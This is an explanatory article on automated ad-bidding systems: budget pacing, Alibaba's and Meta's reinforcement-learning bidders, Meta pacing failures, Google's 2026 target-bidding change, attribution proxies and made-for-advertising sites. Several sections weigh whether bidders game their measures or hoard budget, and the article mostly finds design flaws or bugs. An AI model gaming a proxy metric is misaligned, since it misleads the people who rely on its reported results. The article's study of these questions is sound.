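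*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) lists throttling, PID control, model predictive control and shadow price updates among the methods the industry commonly uses. The simplest form of throttling skips auctions at random, so in the four-impression example it is as likely to skip the third impression as the first. Model predictive control forecasts how spending will respond to different bids, sets a bid, and repeats the calculation as new results come in.

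If *α* never reaches zero, Balseiro and Gur's rule does the same thing as the integral part of a PID controller, adding up all past overspending and multiplying the total by *η*.

Traffic rises and falls during the day, so spending the same amount in every auction is often a poor plan. Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues write in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* that a common approach is to learn a target spending curve from past data and then run a controller that follows it.

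### When every bidder paces at once

Each bidder's multiplier affects the other bidders' multipliers. If Ann lowers hers, Ben may win more impressions and have to lower his too, or he may pay less for the ones he already wins and be able to raise his. It is not obvious that such a market stabilizes, or that it avoids a state in which everyone holds back.

Gaitonde and colleagues prove a lower bound on liquid welfare that holds even if bids never settle. Liquid welfare is the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they received, with each advertiser's total capped at its budget. If every bidder uses the update rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the best achievable, apart from a term that becomes small over many auctions. The result covers both first-price and second-price auctions. Because the bound describes the worst case, real markets may lose less than half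 their value.

The proof relies on a condition that Gaitonde and colleagues call "no unnecessary pacing", which requires the bidder to bid the full value of the impression when *α* is zero. A bidder that held back money for no budgetary reason would break this condition, and the guarantee would not cover it.

*Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* shows that in certain large markets where everyone paces this way, a bidder gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even with complete information about its rivals. The possible gain shrinks as the numbers of auctions and competitors grow. In markets that meet the paper's conditions, a learning system therefore has little to gain by hoarding or by draining other bidders' budgets. A narrow market with three or four regular bidders may not meet those conditions.

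### A learner that spent too early

All of these algorithms have the value of saving built into their formulas. A reinforcement learner has to learn it through training, and an early one at Alibaba failed to. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, trained a neural network to adjust a bidder's multiplier, the number that divides each impression's value. Every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, the network could raise or lower the multiplier by 1%, 3% or 8%, or leave it unchanged.

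The first version's reward at each step was the value of the impressions it had just won. In tests on records of past auctions, it reached 0.418 of the best total achievable in hindsight, because it bid aggressively in the early hours and ran out of money.

Wu and colleagues then changed the reward for each decision to the highest full-day return from any training day on which the bidder had made that decision in the same situation. A second neural network estimated this figure, since a table of every situation would have been too large. The new version reached 0.893 and spread its winnings over the day much as the ideal bidder did.

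The original reward was badly specified because it counted the value of each purchase and ignored the cost. A higher bid nearly always wins more in the next 15 minutes, so the reward at every step favoured spending. In the four-impression example, buying the first impression would earn a reward of 4 under the original scheme. Charging the shadow price of 5/3 for each cent spent would change the reward to 4 − 6⅔, or about −2.7, so the learner would be penalised immediately for buying it. Wu and colleagues considered such a penalty but thought finding the right size would take too much tuning.

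This was not specification gaming, because the learner did poorly even by its own measure. Its training gave later rewards the same weight as immediate ones, so its objective was the value won over the whole day, which is what the advertiser wanted. That objective was sound, but the step-by-step reward was a poor guide to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where every day starts the same way and actions have fixed results, a policy that is optimal under the new reward is optimal under the old one.

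Part of the failure came from too little exploration. Early in training, the network's estimates mostly reflected immediate rewards, so it learned to bid high in the morning. After that, it rarely had money left by the afternoon, which gave it few chances to learn what an afternoon budget could buy.

This is the opposite of hoarding. According to the instrumental argument, a capable system will value money as a means to later rewards, but this one hadn't learned to save it for a few hours. In a separate comparison on the same data, a bidder that never changed its multiplier averaged 0.526 of the best result. A hand-written rule that compared the share of budget left with the share of the day left averaged 0.807, and the finished learning system averaged 0.924.

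In the 2018 experiment, the failed version was a comparison model run on past auctions, and Alibaba deployed the framework with the repaired reward.

### How production bidders learn now

Exploration is expensive for an automated bidder because every experiment spends a customer's money. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* that Meta does not run half-trained bidders on live traffic because, at the company's scale, a policy only slightly worse than the existing one could lose millions of dollars within hours.

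Meta therefore kept the random bid changes in its training data small, usually about 5% of the bid and never more than 50%. Even so, the changes cut performance by about 0.5% during the two weeks of data collection, close to the most the company would accept. The algorithm then learned only from the recorded data.

An algorithm that learns from past records may overestimate how well a bid would do if that bid never appears in the data, and it has no live trials to correct the mistake. Training then pushes the policy towards those bids. Meta used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar bids. In a simulator, a weak penalty led to abrupt swings in performance, a strong one left the policy almost unchanged, and one in between gave steady gains of more than 0.5%.

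The gains in Meta's two live tests were smaller. Even with about 50 billion impressions in each test, the plausible range for the gain was 0.05% to 0.30% in the first and 0.03% to 0.27% in the second. Korenkevych and colleagues note that their cautious approach limits what the method can achieve, because the new policy has to keep the old formula and stay close to the old bids.

Nothing in Meta's training objective favours hoarding. It rewards only the value of auctions won within the week, and it discounts later conversions, so that one at the end of the week counts for only about 13% as much as one at the start. If the discounting affected timing at all, it would have slightly encouraged earlier spending.

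At Alibaba, by contrast, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* that simulators are too inaccurate to train on. They scored ten bidding policies in a simulator and then tested them on the live system. The policy that scored best in the simulator came ninth in the live test, 2.5% below the baseline, while the one that scored worst in the simulator beat the baseline by 3.8%. The four that scored best in the simulator did worse live, on average, than the other six.

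Mou and colleagues trace the errors to two main gaps in the simulator. It left out the stage in which Alibaba's real system shortlists about a hundred ads from around a million before the final auction. It also held market prices constant, whereas real prices depend on everyone's bids.

Their alternative collects data from the live system within a safety zone. For a limited part of a campaign, the bidder tries bids within a fixed distance of those an existing, trusted policy would make. Under some assumptions about how quickly results change with bids, Mou and colleagues prove a limit on how much value this can lose. They then retrain the policy on the new data and repeat the process.

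The training method affects which strategies a bidder could learn. A bidder trained in a simulator with constant prices cannot learn to drain rivals' budgets. Live training removes that barrier in principle, but a bidder restricted to a narrow safety zone is still unlikely to learn the strategy, because it would probably require large, sustained changes to the bids.

### Has a bidder kept money from its advertiser?

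These accounts of production systems and the related pacing research contain no documented case of a deployed bidder withholding budget against its advertiser's interest. This is fairly weak evidence that it never happens, because much of the work comes from companies reporting improvements to their own products and would be unlikely to include an advertiser's complaint about unspent money.

Theory gives better grounds for doubting that pacing algorithms hoard budget. A value maximiser gains nothing from leftover money, and the platform that runs it usually earns nothing until the money is spent, so it has a commercial reason to spend. The better-known complaints are about bidders that spend too much. Bidders that learn to keep prices low together may also save money, but they do so by paying less for impressions, not by buying fewer.

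Unspent budget has several ordinary explanations, including a strict target, low traffic, a bad forecast or a badly tuned controller. To show that a bidder is hoarding budget, an investigator would have to find impressions it could have won within its target while it still had money, and then rule out forecasting error. That requires records of the auctions the bidder lost as well as those it won. Outside advertisers generally don't have these records, but Wu and colleagues had them for Alibaba's campaigns, so they could calculate the best possible result.

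## Why do automated bidders spend more than advertisers expect?

A campaign can cost more than its advertiser expected because the platform's rules let it exceed the daily budget, because a fault broke its pacing, or because the bidder treats the advertiser's limit as a goal to reach. Only the last involves a change in the bidder's goal, and in the clearest recent case Google's engineers made that change themselves.

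### A daily budget is an average

On most large platforms, a daily budget limits average spending, so an advertiser can spend more than that on any particular day. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can cost up to twice their daily budget in a day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month (the average month has 30.4 days). A $10 daily budget therefore allows $20 in a day and $304 in a month. If Google's system overshoots and shows $23 worth of ads in one day, the advertiser pays only $20.

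According to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, campaigns sometimes exceed their daily budget because traffic varies, and they do better by spending more on busy days and less on quiet ones. Any good pacing algorithm would do the same. But advertisers can't opt out or use the daily budget as a hard cap for a single day.

Google also recalculates the monthly limit when the advertiser changes the budget, which can excuse earlier overspending. Suppose a campaign with a $10 daily budget spends $200 in the first half of September, $50 more than the average allows. If the advertiser leaves the budget alone, the system must spend less in the second half. If the advertiser raises it to $11 on the 16th, the new limit is the $200 already spent plus 15 days at $11, or $365, so the campaign doesn't have to make up the extra $50.

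Meta can spend up to 75% more than an advertiser's daily budget in a single day. Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility* reports that the limit used to be 25%, so the most Meta could spend in a day on a $20 budget rose from $25 to $35. It also quotes Meta's promise not to spend more than seven times the daily budget in a week. If the advertiser lets groups of ads share their budgets, a group with $10 a day can borrow $2 from the others and spend up to $21 in one day. Amazon's *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023) allows spending of up to double the daily budget in a day, with the budget averaged over a month. For ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Daily budgets* allows up to double the budget in a day and seven times the budget in a week.

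In June 2026, Google began pacing campaigns to spend their full monthly limit even if advertisers switch them off on certain days, such as weekends. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget that ran on 20 days a month, the system used to aim for $2,000. It now aims for the full limit of $3,040 by spending more on the days when the campaign runs. The limit itself has not changed. An advertiser who still wants to spend $2,000 has to cut the daily budget to about $66.

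Advertisers sued Google over daily budgets in *CLRB Hanson v. Google*, a class action that began in 2005, alleging breach of contract, unfair competition and false advertising. The plaintiffs' law firm, Susman Godfrey, announced that the court had given preliminary approval to a $20 million settlement, with a hearing on final approval due in September 2009. The class included people who had joined Google's ad programme between June 2005 and February 2009 and had paid more than their daily budget on any day. Google called the claims "without merit" but said it was glad to end the case, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Notifies AdWords Customers of $20 Million Settlement* (2009). The dispute was partly about what Google had told its customers, and its help pages now state openly that it can spend up to double the daily budget.

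### When Meta's pacing failed

On 14 February 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of a Philadelphia marketing agency, checked two clients' campaigns on Meta's automated Advantage+ shopping tool. Each had spent about three quarters of its daily budget in less than a couple of hours. The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that the price of a thousand impressions had risen from under $28 to roughly $250, and that the ads brought in almost no revenue. At the higher price, $1,000 buys about 4,000 impressions instead of about 36,000.

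The tool had spent the money too early and at very high prices, but neither campaign had exceeded its daily budget at that point, so a spending cap would not have helped. Williams said the tool repeatedly overspent in the following weeks and ignored the cost caps his agency had set. In early April the agency stopped using Advantage+ and went back to buying ads manually, which took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer to set up.

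Meta apologised and told Williams there had been a platform bug on 14 February, but did not explain what had gone wrong. It refunded the agency almost a month after the incident, following several requests. In April a spokesperson said Meta had fixed "a few technical issues" in its ads platform and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers.

Other buyers reported actual overspending. In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), Ashvin Melwani, the marketing chief of a supplement brand, said that hourly spending on three campaigns nearly quadrupled late one day in March, taking him $9,200 over budget. A few weeks later, a campaign that normally spent about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour. Meta replied that one advertiser's results did not reflect a broader problem with its tools, and that it had reduced the number of disruptions since the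 previous year.

A larger failure occurred in 2023. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* describes a Sunday when campaigns spent more than double their daily caps between about 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., hours in which they normally spend almost nothing. Some large brands lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Meta blamed a technical issue, and its account managers suggested that advertisers would get back only part of the money.

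The problem returned in late 2025. Advertisers told AdExchanger that campaigns were using up their whole daily budget, and sometimes 150% of it or more, in the first hour of the day (*Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)*, 2025). The traffic was poor, and no budget was left by the time customers were awake and shopping. Three advertisers also saw prices fall to around $10 per thousand impressions, where they usually paid $30 to $60, because the system was buying cheap views from people unlikely to purchase anything. Meta said it had fixed a few bugs and saw no further worrying trends, but six advertisers reported new problems afterward. Refunds were hard to get because Meta had shown the ads to real people. An agency buyer said that large brands received credits for six- or seven-figure losses, while small advertisers had little recourse.

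These accounts come from people with a complaint, many of them anonymous, and can't be used to determine what share of campaigns went wrong or why. A budget could run out by early morning because spending data reached the controller late or not at all, or because a prediction model suddenly overestimated sales.

A learned strategy is a much less likely explanation. Specification gaming raises the measured score, but these campaigns recorded very few sales, so they did badly even by the bidder's own measure. Spending the day's money at 2 a.m. also leaves the bidder with less to use later, the opposite of what the instrumental argument predicts. Meta collected the money, but that alone is not evidence of intent, and Meta returned some of it.

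### Google turns a ceiling into a goal

In August 2026, Google deliberately changed how it bids for campaigns that have a target CPA or target ROAS and are labeled "Limited by budget". Such campaigns often beat their targets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion whose conversions have been costing $5. After the change, they will cost closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

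If the campaign spends $1,000 either way, it gets about 100 conversions instead of 200. If a shop earns $12 on each sale before advertising costs, its profit would fall from $1,400 to $200.

Google announced the change in June and emailed advertisers in early July. It also provided a tool that compares each campaign's target with its recent results and offers to update the target. The new behaviour covers Search, Shopping and Travel campaigns, as well as Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns, which run across several Google services. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, and app campaigns kept the old behaviour. The rollout ended on 27 August, according to *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026).

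### Does the new bidder solve the textbook problem?

In the textbook problem of maximising conversions under a budget and a cost limit, the cost limit stops mattering when the budget runs out first, so the best bid is *vⱼ* / *α*, as it is with a budget alone. Frederick Vallaeys, whose company Optmyzr sells software for managing Google campaigns, uses the same formula to explain the old results. His analogy in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* is a shopper who has $100 and is told to pay no more than $2 a snack on average. The shopper should buy a hundred snacks at $1 rather than fifty at $2.

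The bidding in Google's own example does not solve the textbook problem, which is to get as many conversions as possible within both limits. Buying 200 conversions at $5 each stays within the limits, and so does buying 100 at $10, but a bidder that buys 100 when it could buy 200 has not maximized conversions.

The new bidder seems to be solving a different problem, in which the average cost must equal the target. Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, wrote that the system will "keep your average CPA/ROAS equal to your target", in a comment reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026). With an equality in place of a ceiling, a campaign that spends its whole budget has nothing left to maximise:

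conversions = budget / target CPA = $1,000 / $10 = 100

Total spend stays the same no matter how well the software picks its auctions. It can increase only if the advertiser changes the budget or the target.

Before the change, few advertisers had reason to notice that "target" could mean either a ceiling or a goal. A bidder with a large enough budget usually reaches the ceiling anyway, so both meanings lead to the same bids. The bids differ only when the budget is tight. Many advertisers had combined a loose target with a tight budget, which made the software look for bargains. Vallaeys thinks they have lost a useful form of control.

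Google has not published the mechanism. One simple way to get the new result would be to bid as though the budget were unlimited, then stop or skip auctions at random to stay within it. This would resemble the bidder in the four-impression example that bought whatever it could afford. It would also fit what Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which manages Google Ads for retailers, found after the change. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) relays his explanation that Google used to lower the bids of budget-limited campaigns, so most of the auctions they missed were lost to low bids, and that this pattern is now reversing.

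### The case for predictability

Google argues in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that the old behaviour was confusing and made it hard to plan, because results became unpredictable when advertisers adjusted their budgets. The problem is real, since a campaign with little money buys the cheapest conversions first, so each increase in budget buys more expensive ones and the average cost rises.

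The table below extends Google's example with invented figures for larger budgets. It assumes the campaign can get at most 300 conversions at an average cost of $10.

| Budget | Conversions under the old behaviour | Conversions under the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 at $5.00 | 100 at $10 |
| $2,000 | 260 at $7.69 | 200 at $10 |
| $3,000 | 300 at $10 | 300 at $10 |

Under the new behaviour, every extra $1,000 buys another 100 conversions. The advertiser is never better off than under the old behaviour, and is worse off at any budget below $3,000. The new behaviour also makes a bigger budget look like a better deal. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $3,000 used to buy 100 more conversions at $20 each and now buys 200 more at $10 each, but only because the first $1,000 now buys 100 conversions instead of 200.

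Google advises advertisers who liked their old results to lower the target to match them. In the example, a $5 target should restore the 200 conversions, as long as the market stays the same. If prices fall and the campaign could get conversions for $4 each, the old system would have bought 250 with the same money, while the new one would aim for $5 and buy 200. If prices rise and the campaign can't spend its full budget for less than $6 per conversion, the old system would have bought about 167, at a price still well below the original $10 limit. The new one would have to leave some of the budget unspent to keep its average at $5. The advertiser has to keep adjusting the target as prices change, which is the sort of work automated bidding was meant to take over.

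For a fixed budget, Google suggests switching to Maximize Conversions, which has no cost target and tries to spend the whole budget on as many conversions as possible. This gives the same result as before while conversions are cheap, but the software will keep buying if their average cost rises to $15. An advertiser who wants a ceiling on both total spending and average cost now has to watch one of them personally or pay for other software to do it.

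Google also says that the change "will not directly result in increased spend". This is correct for a campaign that already used its full budget, since the advertiser pays the same total but gets less for it. However, the change only corrects costs that are below target. In *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, Rijo (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Marvin whether it would help a campaign paying $125 against a $100 target, Marvin replied, "Yeah. No, it won't." This is less damning than it sounds, because the old system was already supposed to bring such a campaign's costs down. Rijo sees the change, together with court findings on Google's ad pricing, as part of a pattern of Google putting its own revenue first.

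Google had a commercial reason to prefer the new behaviour, but it also gave two months' notice and told advertisers how to keep roughly what they had. Advertisers who never read the notice are the most likely to lose, because Google doesn't adjust targets automatically. The change can't be specification gaming by the software, because Google redefined the target, the bidder didn't have to learn anything, and pursuing the new target reduced the number of conversions it recorded.

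### What happened to returns and prices

Before the change, the median budget-limited campaign in smec's data beat its ROAS target by about 20%, but within three weeks it was roughly matching the target (Rijo, 2026, *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*). For a shop with a target of $4 in sales per dollar of advertising, $1,000 of advertising would have brought in $4,800 before the change and $4,000 after it, a loss of one sixth. The campaign in Google's example lost half, but it had been beating its target by far more.

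In Ryan's earlier data, the median price of a click rose for budget-limited campaigns and moved away from the median for other campaigns. At one British homeware retailer, the median went from about 17p to 27p in a week. Ryan thinks the limited campaigns had been getting cheap clicks with low bids, and that these clicks now go to campaigns with larger budgets. If so, some advertisers gained from the change without doing anything.

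All these figures come from smec's analysis of campaigns it can access. smec works for retailers, so the results may not apply to a law firm or a software company buying leads. It also has something to sell, and its *The 2026 Q4 Playbook* was promoting a workaround based on restructuring campaigns before the change. Still, smec's hosts accepted Google's diagnosis and agreed that the change did what Google had said it would. They complained about its speed, since Google had promised a gradual adjustment.

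Measuring how much of the movement the change caused is harder. Vallaeys suggests using campaigns with ample budgets as a comparison group, because Google did not alter their bidding. But if those campaigns picked up the cheap clicks that the others lost, the change affected them too, and comparing the groups will overstate the harm to budget-limited campaigns. Smec's hosts also say that some unaffected advertisers raised their ROAS targets anyway, which would have lowered their bids just as Google was raising other advertisers' bids. A cleaner test would have kept the old behaviour for a random sample of whole markets, but only Google could have run it.

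## Do bidders exploit the measures they are told to maximise?

An advertiser that asks for conversions will get those its attribution rule counts. Under last-click attribution, a common rule, an ad gets credit for a sale if the buyer clicked it within a set period, often seven days, and clicked no other ad afterwards. The rule depends only on the order and timing of events, so it doesn't measure incrementality, the industry's word for added sales. Sales records can't show whether an ad made the difference for any one shopper, because they don't show what that shopper would have done otherwise.

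### Two shoppers

Suppose a shop sets a target of $10 per conversion, and two people are browsing. Dana has shoes in her online basket and a 50% chance of buying them this week, whether or not she sees an ad. Eli has never heard of the shop, and an ad would raise his chance of buying from 1% to 6%. To keep things simple, the shop credits every sale to an ad if the buyer saw one that week.

A bidder that values impressions by the chance of a recorded conversion would pay up to $5 (50% of $10) to show Dana an ad and up to 60 cents to show Eli one. The shop should pay nothing for Dana's impression, because the ad has no effect on Dana, and up to 50 cents for Eli's.

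The table shows what happens if the shop spends $500 on a thousand people like Dana, or on a thousand like Eli, at 50 cents an ad.

| | A thousand Danas | A thousand Elis |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversions | 500 | 60 |
| Cost per recorded conversion | $1.00 | $8.33 |
| Added sales | 0 | 50 |
| Cost per added sale | No added sales | $10.00 |

Both campaigns meet the target, and the useless one looks eight times as good. A manager who saw only the recorded figures would probably give it more money.

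Attribution can also miss sales that an ad did cause. *Is Meta Incremental?*, published by Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, found that for brands with several sales channels, 32% of the effect of Meta ads was on sales through Amazon, physical shops and similar channels. Tracking code on the brand's own website would not record those sales.

### eBay turns off its ads

eBay had a great many Danas. Like other retailers, it bought ads on searches for its own name, so someone who typed "eBay shoes" saw a paid link to eBay as well as a free one. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe what happened when the company stopped. In March 2012 it switched these ads off on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines and left them running on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links,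 and the ads turned out to have no measurable short-term benefit.

eBay ran a larger test of ads on other searches, such as those for a type of guitar. It stopped these ads in about 30% of American regional markets, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales in similar markets. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who bought just as much without the ads. Blake and colleagues estimate that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent, with a plausible range from 3 cents to more than a dollar.

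A conventional analysis of the same business, which compared advertising spending with sales, gave a return of over 1,600%. But the two would rise together even if the ads persuaded no one, because people who want to buy something search for it, and their searches trigger ads.

eBay was already a household name, so a little-known shop would have fewer Danas and more to gain. The experiments also measured short-term sales, and might miss a customer who came back a year later. As for the software, eBay used algorithms to manage more than 100 million keywords, but it was people who put the company's own name on the list.

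### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

One repair is to change the formula. If *V* is what a conversion is worth, the two kinds of bid are:

standard bid = *V* × (chance of a conversion with the ad)

lift-based bid = *V* × (chance with the ad − chance without it)

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, tried the second formula on Yahoo's buying platform. Nobody can observe the lift for one person, so they trained a single prediction model on users' whole browsing histories, including those of people who had seen no ad. For each impression, they estimated lift as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the extra ad. Because lift is usually small, they also scaled the bids up. Otherwise the new bidder would have lost nearly every auction to rivals using the standard formula.

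They then split users at random into three equal groups. One saw no ads from the campaigns, one got the standard bidder and one got the lift-based bidder. For a week, five advertisers each divided their budget equally between the two bidders. In the table, "added" conversions are those beyond the number in the group that saw no ads.

| Advertiser | Conversions credited to each bidder | Added by the standard bidder | Added by the lift-based bidder |
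|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The advertisers paid per credited conversion, so equal budgets bought equal credit. For the fourth advertiser, 200 credited conversions stood for 124 added ones under one bidder and 579 under the other, and the attribution record gave no hint of the difference. (The third advertiser's gap is small enough to be chance.)

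Across all five campaigns, the standard bidder earned 18.8 credited conversions and added 24.7 conversions per $1,000 of ad space, while the lift-based bidder earned 17.2 and added 58.9. By these rates, switching from the lift-based bidder to the standard one raised the proxy, credited conversions, by 9% and cut added conversions by more than half, which makes the proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

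The industry may not have switched because buying platforms would have lost money, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. A platform charges the advertiser $100 per credited conversion and can buy either of two impressions for $3.50. An ad would raise the first user's chance of converting from 3% to 4%, and the second user's from 0.1% to 2%. The platform expects a fee of $4 for the first user and $2 for the second, so it would make 50 cents on the first impression and lose $1.50 on the second, even though the second ad raises the chance of converting by more.

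Xu and colleagues suggest paying the platform only for the share of the result that its ad causes. The ad accounts for a quarter of the first user's chance of converting, so the expected fee drops from $4 to $1. It accounts for 95% of the second user's chance, so that fee drops only from $2 to $1.90. The second impression is now the better one to buy, but because it costs $3.50, the platform would also need a higher price per conversion to break even.

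*A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki, 2022) reports that the industry still hadn't widely accepted lift-based bidding, and gives the billing rule as one reason. In its experiments on a real campaign, lift-based bidding was the most profitable choice for both platforms and advertisers, so the conflict between them may depend on the details of the contract and the auction.

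### Tests of Performance Max and Advantage+

By default, Google's Performance Max campaigns can bid on searches for the advertiser's own name ("brand searches"), which eBay found were not worth buying. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) describes tests that divided the United States into three comparable groups of regions: one without Performance Max ads, one with them, and one with them but excluding brand searches.

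Excluding brand searches brought in more added revenue in half of the experiments, but because the gains were larger than the losses, it brought in 24% more on average. It also reduced the cost of winning a new customer in every experiment that measured it, by between 19% and 60%. That is what one would expect if the software had been spending part of the budget on people who already knew the shop.

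In one of Haus's own case studies, however, Performance Max brought the kitchenware brand Caraway nearly twice as much revenue when brand searches were included, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Brands with expensive products also tended to do better with brand searches included. Haus thinks this is because these brands make few sales, so removing brand searches leaves the software with too little data to learn from. Google's figures still overstated the results of Caraway's campaign by 33%.

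The evidence on Meta's Advantage+ comes from Haus' *The Meta Report*, a 2025 analysis of 640 experiments. According to AdExchanger, the report found that Advantage+ beat manually run campaigns in only 42% of tests. It brought in 12% less added revenue per dollar while spending 18% less per day. Smaller budgets normally earn a better return, so the shortfall may be worse than it looks. However, these advertisers spent an average of $14 million a year on Meta and presumably had skilled people running their manual campaigns, so a small advertiser might get more from automation.

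Neither result proves that the software was targeting people who would have bought anyway, since a campaign can do badly for many other reasons. A better test keeps the platform the same and changes the objective. Meta made this possible in April 2025, when, according to the measurement company LiftLab, it added incremental attribution to its ad tools. This setting credits only conversions that Meta's model estimates would not have happened without the ad. Advertisers can use it just for reporting or have the system optimise for it.

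Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compared optimising for incremental attribution with optimising for standard attribution, measuring results with controlled experiments rather than Meta's own reports. In tests from July 2024 to June 2025, the incremental objective earned 0.80 times as much added revenue per dollar as the standard one (80% range 0.58 to 1.10). In tests over the following year, it earned 1.26 times as much (1.11 to 1.43). The first range includes 1, so the early disadvantage could have been chance, but the evidence for the later advantage is stronger.

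Haus warns that the mix of brands differed between the two years. Brands that sell only through their own websites had the best result, 1.38, and far more of them took part in the second year. The figure for brands that also sell elsewhere was 1.02, which is practically no difference. An objective closer to what the advertiser wants did not automatically give better results, because Meta's estimate of what an ad caused is a prediction that can be wrong.

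### Sites built to carry ads

Many campaigns have goals other than sales. A brand that wants people to know its name may ask for viewable impressions, clicks, or reach, which is the number of different people who see an ad. By the usual industry standard, a display ad is viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second, whether or not anyone looks at it.

Made-for-advertising sites are built to score well on such measures. A typical one spreads a trivial story over a long slideshow, surrounds each slide with ads and buys its visitors through cheap links on other sites. If a visitor costs the site 3 cents and sees 40 ads that sell for $2 per thousand, the site earns 8 cents and keeps 5.

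Suppose a bidder has to find viewable impressions at the lowest cost. A news site charges $5 per thousand impressions, of which 60% are viewable, so a thousand viewable impressions cost $8.33. A made-for-advertising site charges $2 per thousand, of which 80% are viewable, so a thousand viewable impressions cost $2.50. The bidder will buy from the second site for as long as that site has space to sell. An instruction to get cheap clicks can also lead the bidder to buy from such sites, because pages crowded with ads collect accidental taps. So can an instruction to reach as many people as possible for the money. This can happen even when the visitors are real people; faked clicks and conversions are a separate problem.

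The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, published in 2023 by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, followed $123 million of spending by 21 companies across 35.5 billion impressions. Made-for-advertising sites took about 15% of the money and 21% of the impressions. Of every dollar that entered a buying platform, 29 cents went on fees and 35 cents on ads that were not viewable, not measurable, shown to bots or placed on made-for-advertising sites. The remaining 36 cents paid for ads that met the study's standards. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, 59% of the spending went through open marketplaces, where anyone can buy and low-quality sites are more common than in invitation-only deals.

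The share of spending that went to made-for-advertising sites then fell quickly. It was 0.39% in ANA's benchmark for the third quarter of 2025, half the level of the previous quarter. ANA's *Q2 2026 Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*, released in August 2026, found that 45.1% of spending reached ads that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on such sites, while 10.1% still went to ads nobody could see. ANA calls 45.1% a new high, but its 2025 release gave 47.1% for what seems to be the same measure, so small movements in the series may not mean much.

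The companies in the benchmark agreed to have their buying examined, and probably take more care than most. Even among them, the better performers turned 54.0% of their spending into qualifying ads in early 2026 and the weaker ones 32.1%, according to ANA. It attributes good results to buyers who actively manage quality and choose where their ads can run, which suggests the improvement came from people narrowing what the bidders could buy. The benchmark also measures where ads are placed rather than whether they lead to sales. An ad on a made-for-advertising site counts as waste by definition, without an experiment to show that it had no effect.

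### Who sees a job ad

A bidder that looks for the cheapest audience can also leave people out. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They aimed it at all adult men and women, with a maximum bid that started at 20 cents a click. Men saw it over 20% more often than women, and the gap was about 45% between the ages of 35 and 44.

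Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so the software is unlikely to have learned that women don't click on such ads. Women also use Facebook at least as much as men do. Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether the gap in who saw the ad was wider in countries where fewer women work or go to school, and found no consistent sign that it was.

They favour price as the explanation. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Women make most household purchases, so retailers compete hard to reach them. In data from one online retailer, women who clicked were also more likely than men who clicked to put something in their basket. An advertiser that bids the same amount for everyone therefore loses a larger share of the auctions for women. If rivals outbid the careers ad in 50 of every 100 auctions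 for women and 40 of every 100 for men, men will see it 20% more often, even if no part of the system has information about gender.

Smaller American tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women. The gap was widest on Instagram, where women received about 14% of impressions. Men there were also more likely to click, so the ad system may have learned to favour them, adding to the effect of price. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see inside any of the auctions and call their explanation suggestive.

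This differs from gaming because the clicks on the careers ad were real and the website wanted them. When a bidder pays to show Dana an ad, by contrast, the measure counts a sale that the ad did not cause. The careers website also wanted men and women to see its ad equally, but its instructions only made both eligible to see it. Measuring clicks better would not change that. The advertiser would need to add a second requirement. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to do this by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads under its rules against discrimination in job advertising.

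### Did the bidders find the flaw themselves?

In the best-documented cases, engineers wrote the flaw into the bidder's formula. The standard formula uses a prediction model, which correctly learns from past data that people with full baskets tend to buy. The formula then multiplies the chance of a sale by its value and ignores what would have happened without the ad. Xu and colleagues call this strategy "categorically suboptimal by design". The robot arm that flipped its Lego block had to stumble on a solution its designers hadn't foreseen, but a bidder can overpay for Dana just by following its formula.

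Made-for-advertising sites involve even less learning by the bidder. Their owners studied the measures and built pages that score well on them, and bidders bought the ad space through an ordinary search for low prices.

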